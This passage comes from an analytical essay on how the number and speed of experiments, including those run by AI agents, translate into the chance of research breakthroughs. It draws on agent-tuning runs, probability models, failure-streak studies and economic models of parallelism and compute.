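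The agent found 20 small changes on a 12-layer model, and their gains still added up in the larger, 24-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Training became 1.12 times faster, an average gain of about 0.6% per change.

An earlier run from the same project kept a far larger share. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of 83 experiments with 15 "kept improvements". The first of the 15 is the baseline, so the agent kept 14 of 82 changes, or 17%. In this version, the agent edits the code, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip, and keeps the edit if the validation loss is lower than the best so far.

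Three differences probably explain most of the gap:

- **The starting point had more room for improvement.** The early run used a stripped-down program with a new five-minute limit. One of the first successes was to halve the batch, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, which fits more adjustments into five minutes. The longer run started from a model that Karpathy had already tuned carefully by hand.
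- **The run was shorter.** Easy improvements run out. In another project's logs, analysed in *Rehearse* (2026), the share of an agent's changes that improved the score fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards. The average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.
- **The standard was lower.** The early run accepted any fall in the loss from a single test. One of its kept improvements was a gradual start to the learning rate, known as warmup. A commenter on GitHub quoted Karpathy's later note that the warmup "did NOT reproduce" and that a particular random seed "also didn't help". A better seed is only luck, so no one should expect it to help again.

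Tan also reports an interim count of 29 improvements kept from 276 experiments in the larger setup. If this was the same run that reached 700 experiments, the final 20 must have been selected more strictly, because a running total of kept changes can't fall. The 17% is the share of quick tests that beat the best score so far, and the 3% is the share that went into a package that also worked on a larger model.

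Other automated projects show how much the success rate depends on the standard for accepting a change. The agent in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) worked on programs for games in which players do better by cooperating. It kept any change that beat the best score, however slightly, and 47 of 93 passed. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a stricter rule that keeps lucky results from becoming the new baseline. A gain counts immediately only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, and a smaller gain must appear again with a second seed.

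The agent's successes were also mostly adjustments to existing settings. On Hacker News, Karpathy described a second round that cut the time from 1.8 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project, and this time it also wrote some new architecture code that helped.

### Ideas, web pages and proofs

The highest success rate comes from ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of Karpathy's method on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old program for generating web pages. Willison (2026) reported 93 saved changes from around 120 experiments and a 53% speed improvement on benchmarks. If each saved change came from a different successful experiment, the success rate was 78%. This is plausible because each change was quick to test and the results were clear. The agent could time the program directly and run 974 existing tests to check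 whether it had broken anything.

Success rates are much lower when counted per idea. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that tries to improve the method in a published paper. The system needed about ten ideas per paper to get one success. Human reviewers rejected some ideas before testing, so the success rate per tested idea was above 10%. The project also aimed for only one success per paper, which is much easier than finding as many as possible. The paper contrasts this with DeepScientist, a larger project that generated about 5,000 ideas and counted 21 (0.4%) that led to genuine innovations.

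Companies test ideas for their websites with A/B tests, in which some visitors see the original page and others see a new version, and the company compares how many in each group buy something or sign up. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) contains 318 past tests from seven industries. Somebody had presumably thought each new version worth trying, but the new version won 137 of the tests (43%), the original won 113 (36%), and 68 were inconclusive. The tests were selected for a benchmark, and the selection may have favoured clear results, so 43% could be too high for website tests in general.

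Mathematics is easier to judge than machine learning because a proof is either right or wrong. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

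Each attempt in this count is a whole problem, and partial progress can count as a success, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the rate for changes to the transformer. More importantly, a correct proof stays correct, whereas a training method that works at 1.2 billion parameters may fail at 3 billion. Machine-learning researchers therefore have to test a successful method further to find out whether it works at larger scales.

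| Source | What counted as an attempt | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | An idea generated by AI | A genuine innovation | 0.4% |
| Karpathy's longer run, from Kahn | An agent's change to a small model | Selected for a package that sped up a larger model | 3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A published change | Passed the corrected threshold and trained stably at 3 billion parameters | 5% |
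| OpenAI's mathematics release | A problem given to the model | A solution or some progress | 9% |
| *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* | An idea generated by AI | Beat the method in the original paper | About 10% |
| Karpathy's earlier run, from Tan | An agent's change, tested for five minutes | Any fall in validation loss | 17% |
| *Squoosh Bench* | A new version of a web page | Beat the original page | 43% |
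| *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* | An agent's change to a program | Any gain over the best score | 51% |
| Willison | An agent's change to Liquid | Saved in the final code | Up to 78% |

The figures from Zhao and colleagues and from Karpathy's longer run are the most relevant to forecasting AI progress, because both include a test on a larger model. They suggest that a few percent of plausible changes to a well-tuned language model give an improvement that persists at a larger size. The true rate could easily be several times higher, because many of the Tencent team's weaker candidates also did well on the larger model.

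### A success is not a breakthrough

The successes in these counts are mostly tiny. Karpathy's 20 changes together made training 1.12 times faster, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer, the lower of the two discussed earlier, was 7.2-fold. If training time is a fair measure of compute, matching it would take about 17 packages of the same size:

ln 7.2 / ln 1.12 = 17

At 700 experiments per package, that is about 12,000 experiments, even if the later ones were as productive as the first. The falling returns in *Rehearse* suggest they would be less productive. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports a similar limit on the size of discoveries. People picked 50 promising ideas for an AI research system to test. Experts validated six discoveries from these tests, and outside reviewers judged the six to be incremental at best.

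None of these rates measures how often an idea as large as the transformer turns up. The 19 changes tested at Tencent, the 51 variants from 2021 and Karpathy's 700 experiments add up to 770 tests, and none produced a measured gain of that size. If the tests were independent draws from the same pool, which is a generous assumption, a true rate above 0.4% would have produced at least one such gain with at least 95% probability. The highest rate that fits these results is therefore about one large breakthrough per 260 experiments, but they are also consistent with one per 240,000, the invented rate used earlier to illustrate the forecasting argument.

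An idea that produces a large gain may also look like an ordinary success when researchers first test it. In the 2021 study, a mixture-of-experts model lowered the loss by 0.053 and SwiGLU lowered it by 0.049, with nearly the same amount of computation per step. Both would have counted as successes, and there was little reason to expect more from one than from the other. Byrnes later put the gain from mixture-of-experts at roughly twofold, while Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 1.17-fold gain from a newer activation function.

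## From the number of attempts to the chance of success

A forecaster who knows how often an experiment produces a breakthrough still needs a rule for turning a number of experiments into a probability. The commenter's forecast uses the simplest rule, which treats experiments as independent and equally likely to succeed. Both assumptions are doubtful, and relaxing them changes how much a forecaster can learn from the number of experiments.

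### Equal and independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the invented field from earlier, researchers run 24,000 experiments a year and make one breakthrough per 240,000 experiments on average. In five years they run 120,000 experiments, which gives them a 39% chance of at least one breakthrough. If they work twice as fast, they run 240,000 in the same five years, and the chance rises to 63%.

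For rare events, the Poisson formula used earlier gives the same answers from the yearly rate alone. Over five years, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39% at 0.1 breakthroughs a year and 1 − e^(−1) = 63% at 0.2.

Doubling the rate less than doubles the probability, because some of the additional breakthroughs fall in periods that would have had one anyway. The average wait does halve, from ten years to five. The median wait is shorter than the average, 6.9 years at the lower rate and 3.5 at the higher, because a few very long waits pull up the average.

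In this model, each experiment has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. If the expected wait for a breakthrough is ten years at the start, it is still ten years after a decade without one.

### When some successes are harder than others

The formula works well for repeated attempts at a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on language models that attempted each of 128 mathematics problems many times. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But the average of this chance across all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law.

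The difference arises because the problems are not equally hard. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of solving a problem in one half of a set and a 1% chance in the other half, so that the average success rate is 25.5%. After 20 attempts at each problem, 41% of the problems would remain unsolved, nearly all from the hard half. If every problem had the average success rate, only 0.3% would remain unsolved.

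Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the long-run pattern depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. A short record also provides the least information about these problems. A problem with a success rate of one in a million looks the same after 1,000 failures as one the model can never solve.

Breakthroughs probably differ in difficulty too. If researchers tend to find the easy ones first, future breakthroughs will take more experiments on average than past ones did, and a forecast that multiplies the past rate of breakthroughs per experiment by the new number of experiments will be too optimistic.

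### When nobody knows the chance

A forecaster who doesn't know p can estimate it from past failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to do this in the 18th century. He first treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on each observation. After n failures and no successes, his rule of succession gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) that the next trial succeeds.

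*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI. Researchers had failed to build AGI in the 64 years since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule implies, before any research has taken place, a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

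His alternative keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- when serious research began
- what counts as one trial
- the chance of success on the first trial
- how fast failures should lower that chance, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier successes.

With one imaginary success and a first-trial chance of 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1 / (N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (N − 1 + n + m). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred an N of about 300. After 64 failures, that gives a chance of 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4%, of at least one success in the next 16 trials. He based this N on comparisons with other ambitious projects, including 11 that took a median of 75 years, and described all these comparisons as fairly weak. Because the starting chance is so low, 64 failures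 reduce it only from 1/300 to 1/364.

Changing the definition of a trial greatly changes the forecast, even when the history is the same. The table shows Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high values of the first-trial chance.

| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far | 2% | 8% | 15% |
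| A 1% increase in the most compute ever used to develop an AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The 8% comes from the growth of the field. Davidson used US data to set the normal growth rate of research at 4.3% a year, and estimated that AI research was growing by about 11%. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 past years therefore count as 159 normal years and the 16 future ones as 40, and 40 / (299 + 159 + 40) is 8%. The 15% is higher partly because compute was growing even faster, and partly because Davidson gave half the weight in that estimate to a much later start for serious research, which leaves fewer past failures to count.

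These forecasts are now more than five years old, and Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close existing systems were to AGI. His definitions still matter for the argument from faster experiments, because the commenter counts each experiment as a trial, while Davidson counts each percentage increase. Suppose a field has run 240,000 experiments and continues at 24,000 a year. In five years its total grows by half, which is 41 successive increases of 1%. If it works twice as fast, its total doubles, which is 70 increases. Doubling the speed therefore yields twice as many trials by the commenter's definition but only 1.7 times as many by Davidson's, and over 20 years Davidson's ratio falls to 1.5.

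### The best of many draws

So far we have treated each experiment as either producing a breakthrough or not. But researchers also care about the size of a gain, and they usually keep only the best of many ideas. Even if they can always tell which result is best, how much the best result improves with more attempts depends on the distribution of outcomes.

Many measurements, such as people's heights, roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve in which extreme values are very rare. The best of 100 draws from it is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Ten times as many attempts therefore put the best result only 29% further above the mean, on average.

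The power law described earlier has a much heavier tail. With a minimum value of 1 and an exponent of a, it is a Pareto distribution, and the best of n draws is typically near n^(1/a), the level that one draw in n exceeds. When a is 2, making ten times as many draws typically multiplies the best result by √10, or about 3.2.

| Number of draws | Normal: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Pareto with exponent 2: level that one draw in n exceeds |
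|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 100 |

Doubling the draws from 100 to 200 raises the best draw by 9% in the normal case and by about 41% in the Pareto case. A forecaster therefore can't predict the size of the best discovery well from the number of experiments without also knowing how heavy the distribution's tail is, which nobody has measured for machine learning.

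### How often a record falls

An improvement counts as progress only if it beats the best result so far. If the draws are independent and come from one distribution, the chance that the latest is the best of all is 1/n on draw n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

On average, 700 draws produce about 7 records, counting the first draw, which is automatically a record. Another 700 draws would add only 0.7 on average. The typical number of draws between one record and the next grows by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time.

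Real records arrive much faster than they would if attempts were independent draws. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) studied 1,731 world records in 25 categories of speedrunning, a competition to finish a video game as quickly as possible, and 1,552 improvements in the best score on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. In both datasets, the time between records stayed constant or grew slowly. Some benchmarks had as many as 14 successive best results. With independent draws, reaching the fourteenth would typically take about e^13, or 440,000, times as many attempts as reaching the first.

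One way to keep the model is to assume that the number of attempts grows exponentially. Some economists suppose that researchers combine known techniques, and N techniques can make 2^N combinations. Erdil and Sevilla objected that anyone free to choose both the growth in attempts and the distribution of results could fit almost any series of records. The alternative is that attempts aren't independent, because people start from the current record and improve on it. Karpathy's agent worked this way, and its earlier run set 15 records in 83 experiments, whereas independent draws would have given about five.

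People kept setting records in these datasets, but the average improvement shrank as a power of the number of records so far, with an exponent of about −0.93 in speedrunning and −0.57 in machine learning. At those rates, the tenth improvement is 12% as large as the first in speedrunning and 27% as large in machine learning. Erdil and Sevilla measured improvements on logarithmic scales so that gains near the limit of a score would not be understated. The benchmark series were too short to show whether a power law was the right curve, since an exponential decay curve predicted the next improvement almost as well.

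Individual improvements vary widely around this average. In the fitted model, roughly one in 50 is about ten times larger than the recent norm. This gives some support to counting improvements, because if they arrive twice as fast, the exceptional ones should too. But the norm shrinks over time, and by about the 55th improvement, the chance of one as large as the first is only 2%. An improvement can therefore be exceptional for its time and still be no larger than the early ones.

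### When progress makes further progress harder

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a search model to explain why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, researchers draw possible production techniques from a probability distribution and patent the breakthroughs, which become harder to find as technology advances.

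The rate at which a search produces records, or draws better than all earlier ones, explains how patenting could stay flat while research grew. In a large search, the expected number of records per year is roughly the year's draws divided by all the draws so far, which is the growth rate of the total number of draws. A sixfold rise in research over 40 years is growth of 4.6% a year. If research keeps growing at that rate, records arrive at a constant rate, and if it stops growing, they become rarer. The upper tail of the distribution must also be Pareto for each record to beat the last by the same percentage on average.

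All of this assumes that researchers draw from a fixed distribution. A teaching note from Brown University changes only that assumption, making the value of a new draw proportional to the productivity of the technique it might replace. The chance of success then stays the same as technology advances, so a constant number of researchers produces breakthroughs at a constant rate. The two versions differ on whether each discovery improves the starting point for the next search or only raises the standard that search has to beat.

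The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation in 1995, which Davidson used to justify his percentage trials:

progress per year = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if they make good ideas harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers rises. Jones concluded that φ must be below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century without any lasting acceleration in growth.

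In the long run, each doubling of A requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1−φ), so total research has to double when φ is 0 and quadruple when φ is −1. Davidson also assumed that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that, for any φ below 1, each 1% increase in total research also has a constant chance of producing AGI.

A field whose research effort grows by 11% a year doubles that effort every 6.6 years. If new tools then permanently double everyone's output, the field has the effective research effort it would otherwise have reached 6.6 years later. After a burst of faster growth, it settles 6.6 years ahead of its old course. At one breakthrough per decade, this lead amounts to two-thirds of a breakthrough. In the constant-chance model, by contrast, the breakthrough rate stays doubled, and the field gains an extra breakthrough every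 ten years.

Machine learning may not follow the Jones equation. Erdil and Sevilla found that a similar equation fit the speedrunning records poorly, and their benchmark data were too limited to settle the question. If φ were close to 1, the period of faster growth would last so long that the commenter's simple doubling would be a good approximation for any forecast of practical length.

### Failure streaks in grants and start-ups

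These models differ over whether attempts build on one another. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, tested this on people who failed repeatedly. Their first dataset covers 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for R01 grants, the most common research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, between 1985 and 2015. The second covers 58,111 start-ups with venture capital, involving 253,579 people, between 1970 and 2016. A start-up succeeded if it went public or made a high-value sale or merger, and failed if it had not done so within five years of its first venture investment. (A third dataset, on terrorist attacks, gave broadly similar results.)

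People improved between their first failure and their last one before success, which would not happen if success were pure luck with the same chance every time. Grant reviewers gave clearly better scores to the later applications, and later start-ups attracted larger investments, although the evidence for start-ups was weaker (p = 0.06).

Streaks of failure were longer than luck alone predicts. If the chance of success were constant, the number of people still failing would shrink by the same fraction with each attempt, so the lengths of streaks would follow an exponential distribution. The actual distribution had a much fatter tail. If people learned from every failure, their chance of success would rise and long streaks would be even rarer. Yin and colleagues concluded that neither luck nor learning could explain the streaks by itself.

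The long streaks of failure are weaker evidence against luck than they appear. As with the mathematics problems, the distribution also has a fat tail if people's chances of success differ but stay fixed, because those with poor chances keep failing. But fixed chances can't explain why the same people's scores improved.

To combine luck and learning, Yin and colleagues built a model in which an attempt consists of many separate parts. In a grant application, these might include the budget, the preliminary data and the data management plan. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. For every new attempt, the applicant goes through the parts one by one:

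1. Find the best version of the part among the last k attempts, and call its score x*.
2. With probability (1 − x*)^α, write a new version, which takes one unit of time and receives a random score between 0 and 1.
3. Otherwise reuse the best version, which takes no time.

A good part is therefore less likely to change than a bad one, and α sets how strongly a part's quality affects whether it changes. The main parameter is k, the number of past attempts the applicant draws on. When k is 0, every attempt starts from nothing and success depends only on luck. When k is unlimited, the applicant never loses a good part, so quality rises and each attempt takes less time than the last.

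The rate of improvement has a threshold at k = 1/α. An applicant forgets a good part only after writing k new versions of it in a row. For a part with score x, the chance of this is (1 − x)^(αk), so the part lasts for roughly (1 − x)^(−αk) attempts. The average of this lifetime over all possible scores is finite if αk is less than 1, and the applicant eventually loses even excellent work. If αk is 1 or more, the average is infinite, and good parts can accumulate.

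Yin and colleagues illustrate this with α = 0.6, which puts the threshold at 1.67 attempts. Someone who draws on only the last attempt improves a little and then stagnates, while someone who draws on the last two keeps improving, and their tenth attempt takes about 68% as long as their first. For someone who draws on the last three or more, it takes about 42% as long, and remembering more than three doesn't make long-run improvement any faster.

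The grant and start-up records are consistent with this. Yin and colleagues compared people who eventually succeeded with people who failed and then did not try again for at least five years. The two groups had failed a similar number of times before their last attempt, so the people who succeeded hadn't simply tried more often. Among people with long streaks of failure, the two groups also performed about equally well on their first attempt. By the second attempt, only those who would eventually succeed had improved, although the difference for grants was only just significant.

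Among scientists who eventually won a grant, the time between failures shrank roughly as n^(−0.35), so the tenth gap was about 45% as long as the first. The other group showed no such decline, and the difference was visible by the second gap. Given one scientist from each group, a prediction based only on the timing of their first three failures would rank the eventual winner higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

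Yin and colleagues also looked for signs of reuse in the applications. Among eventual winners, the number of new medical subject terms in each abstract fell at about the same rate as the time between applications. They lacked the data to check this for the unsuccessful group. The study is observational, so some of the difference in timing could come from unrecorded differences in staff, money or encouragement. Resubmissions of the same proposal could also contribute, since they are quick to write, but the main patterns did not change when resubmissions were not counted as successes.

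In this model, the shorter gaps between attempts result from keeping good work, so they are not evidence that faster iteration leads to success in AI research. A tool that halves the time for every attempt leaves k unchanged. With such a tool, a stagnating group makes twice as many attempts in the same time, each with about the same chance of success, as the constant-chance formula assumes. A progressing group gains more, because each additional attempt starts from a better position, provided the earlier results are in before it begins. Two laboratories could belong to different groups even if they ran the same number of experiments at the same speed.

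### Productivity and luck in scientific careers

Some evidence also supports counting attempts. Under the equal-odds rule, associated with the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, each work a creative person produces has about the same chance of success. People who produce more therefore have more successes and more failures, in roughly the same proportion.

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested a related idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They reconstructed thousands of scientific careers in seven disciplines and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

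Scientists tend to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed, and the pattern stayed the same. The timing of the most-cited paper therefore depended on when scientists published most. Within a single career, the number of papers published in a period is a good guide to how likely the biggest success is to fall in that period.

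Counting attempts works less well for comparing people. Sinatra and colleagues built a model in which every scientist's papers come from the same distribution of impact, so that scientists differ only in how much they publish. The model failed to reproduce how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with productivity. It also couldn't explain why the papers with the greatest impact came from people whose other papers were highly cited too.

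They then gave each scientist a personal factor, Q, that stays constant throughout a career. A paper's impact is Q multiplied by a random number, which represents the luck of the project. On a logarithmic scale, the variance from luck is 0.93 and the variance from Q is 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. This seems to favour the person who publishes more, but the arithmetic of the best draw limits the benefit:

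- A typical scientist in the study has about 28 papers. Doubling that number raises the expected impact of the best one by about 30%.
- A scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets 58% more impact from every paper, including the best.
- To match that through volume alone, an average scientist would need about 95 papers instead of 28.

These numbers don't transfer directly to machine learning, because a paper is a much larger unit than an experiment and citations are only a rough measure of a discovery's value. They do show that with more experiments of the same quality, successes become more numerous but the best result improves slowly. A modest improvement in quality can help more than doubling the number of experiments.

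Yin and colleagues found improvement within failure streaks but the study of careers found none over a career, and the two studies measured different kinds of attempt. A scientist's successive papers often address separate questions, whereas people in a failure streak were trying again for the same kind of goal and could reuse what they had already prepared. A machine learning research programme includes both kinds of attempt, since researchers refine some ideas over many experiments and drop others after one.

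The equal-odds rule also covers successes of any kind, whereas forecasters often have a particular one in mind. When Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials to find a good light-bulb filament, it was reasonable to assume that each had the same chance of working. But no number of attempts would have produced an electric light in ancient Greece, because the necessary knowledge and equipment did not exist. The commenter, for example, was waiting for better learning from limited data. If that advance depends on something nobody has discovered yet, the chance per experiment is close to zero until someone does, and past breakthroughs of other kinds are little help in estimating how long that will take.

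## Faster cycles and more experiments at once

A laboratory can get through more experiments by shortening the cycle, so that each result arrives sooner, or by running more experiments at once. The choice matters in Yin and colleagues' model because an attempt benefits from earlier ones only if their results are in before it begins.

Suppose a cycle takes ten days: four of coding, five of training and one of analysis. An AI agent then makes the coding ten times faster.

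- The cycle falls to 0.4 + 5 + 1 = 6.4 days, a speed-up of 10 / 6.4 = 1.56.
- If coding took no time at all, the cycle would still take six days, a speed-up of 1.67.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

The speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large s becomes. To get a speed-up above 1.67, the laboratory in the example has to shorten the training or the analysis.

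As in the earlier 40-hour example, throughput can rise much more. Hands-on work per experiment falls from five days to 1.4, which allows 3.6 times as many experiments. But an average of 3.6 experiments are then training at once instead of one, which requires 3.6 times as many machines. Each new experiment also starts before the results of the previous four are in.

### What a sequence can find

Suppose a researcher wants the best learning rate within some range, and each experiment shows only whether the value tried was too high or too low. Ten experiments run at once, at evenly spaced values, narrow the range to 1/11 of its original width. If the researcher instead runs them one after another, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, each experiment halves the range, and the ten together narrow it to 1/1,024. A single batch would need 1,023 experiments to do as well.

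A few rounds of parallel work can be a good compromise. With k experiments in each of r rounds, the range shrinks by a factor of (k + 1)^r, so two rounds of 31 also narrow it to 1/1,024. At ten days a round, this takes 20 days instead of 100 but requires 62 experiments, about six times as many. Narrowing the range that far in a single round would require 1,023.

Most research questions don't have such a tidy range. A more general advantage of a sequence is that one result can make the next experiment possible. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three small training programs to improve. The agents proposed changes, edited the code, ran the tests and read the results, and no human chose what to try.

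One of the programs trains a small language model within a fixed time. An agent noticed that the program computed attention slowly and replaced the method with a faster one. A later experiment used the saved time to train on more text, which produced about half of the run's total improvement. Simultaneous experiments on the original program might have found the faster method, but none of them could have used the time it saved to train on more text.

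### Ten agents instead of one

Ning and colleagues also measured how well such work runs in parallel. They used Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to reach the lowest loss with a model that fits into 16 megabytes, code included, and trains within ten minutes on eight chips. They tested a single agent, ten agents with identical instructions, and ten specialists, each responsible for one part of the program, such as the optimiser. All the agents could read a shared record of earlier trials, except in a final test where the specialists worked without it.

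| Arrangement | Trials per hour | Improvements in 200 trials | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.26 | 14 | 0.52% |
| Ten identical agents | 16.79 | 10 | 0.60% |
| Ten specialists | 18.15 | 16 | 0.73% |
| Ten specialists without the record | – | 3 | 0.33% |

Ten agents working in parallel without slowing each other down would complete 22.6 trials an hour. The specialists reached 80% of that rate and the identical agents 74%, because they had to share the chips, the queue and the record. A lone agent finished a trial about every 27 minutes. Each specialist took about 33 minutes, roughly a quarter longer, but together the ten specialists completed eight times as many trials per hour as the lone agent.

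Per trial, the specialists did slightly better than the single agent. This doesn't necessarily count against working in sequence, because the specialists were still learning from one another. Each new proposal could draw on all earlier results except those of the nine or so trials still in progress. The single agent had every earlier result but made poor use of them, since 32 of its 200 trials crashed on variations of one idea.

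Removing the record hurt performance far more. The specialists could then see only the best score from earlier trials, and they found no improvement in their last 125 attempts. The best program was already close to the time limit for evaluation. Agents without the record didn't know this and exceeded the limit in 62% of trials, compared with 19% for agents with it. Ning and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be luck, but a difference of 16 improvements to three is hard to attribute to luck.

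The specialists with the record went on to complete 900 trials. The last 700 produced 20 more improvements, but the total reduction in loss only rose from 0.73% to 0.81%. High throughput had quickly brought the agents to the point where little was left to gain. All their successes adapted or combined known techniques, and Ning and colleagues saw nothing as structurally new as the transformer.

### How many researchers can work at once

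Ten agents are few compared with the thousands or millions that an AI company might eventually run. In the Jones equation, a field with enough researchers can advance at any speed. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be a limit on this speed at any given time.

Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, argues that doubling everything that goes into a factory at least doubles its output, because the owner can build a second factory. But research output may not double when the number of researchers does, since two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

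Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same problem, which Trammell calls serial depth. Some computations have to wait for the results of others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical advances.

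The other obstacle is coordination, since a million AI researchers are of little use if they all have the same idea. Ning and colleagues found this problem on a small scale when they grouped agents' proposals by similarity of wording. The identical agents produced about 41 distinct ideas in 200 proposals, while the specialists produced about 135 in the same number. Most of the difference came from assigning each agent a different part of the problem.

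Trammell calls anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once "parallelization technology". A simulator accurate enough to test many factory layouts at the same time would qualify, and so does Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model:

effective research effort = the smaller of (effort available, effort that parallelization technology can absorb)

When AI systems can do all the research themselves, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

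1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual models hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

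Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so we can learn little about the ceiling from history. Switching from people to AI agents could also raise the ceiling sharply, because copies of a model start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results.

He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because a longer study would mix up the effect of agents getting in each other's way with the effect of the problem getting harder as the easy improvements run out. Ning and colleagues' comparison is a small version of this test. In the 11 hours the specialists took to run 200 trials, the single agent would have finished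 about 25. Ten agents therefore seem to be well below the ceiling, but the result doesn't show where it is.

### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Well-coordinated agents still need machines for their experiments. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that a shortage of compute would keep even an unlimited supply of AI researchers from speeding up progress much. According to this objection, researchers have to test changes to a model to find out which ones help, so past a certain point extra researchers only lengthen the queue for the machines.

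Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, with both inputs equally important and set to 1 at today's level, it is:

pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the amount of research labour and K is the amount of compute. The parameter ρ, which determines the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, so adding more of one helps less unless the other also grows. In that case, as L grows without limit and K stays at 1, the term L^ρ approaches 0 and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

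Researchers at Epoch AI had taken an estimate from US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson calculated that, with this value, AI research could reach at most 2^2.5 times today's pace, or just under six times, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, and the result is very sensitive to which value is used.

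| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

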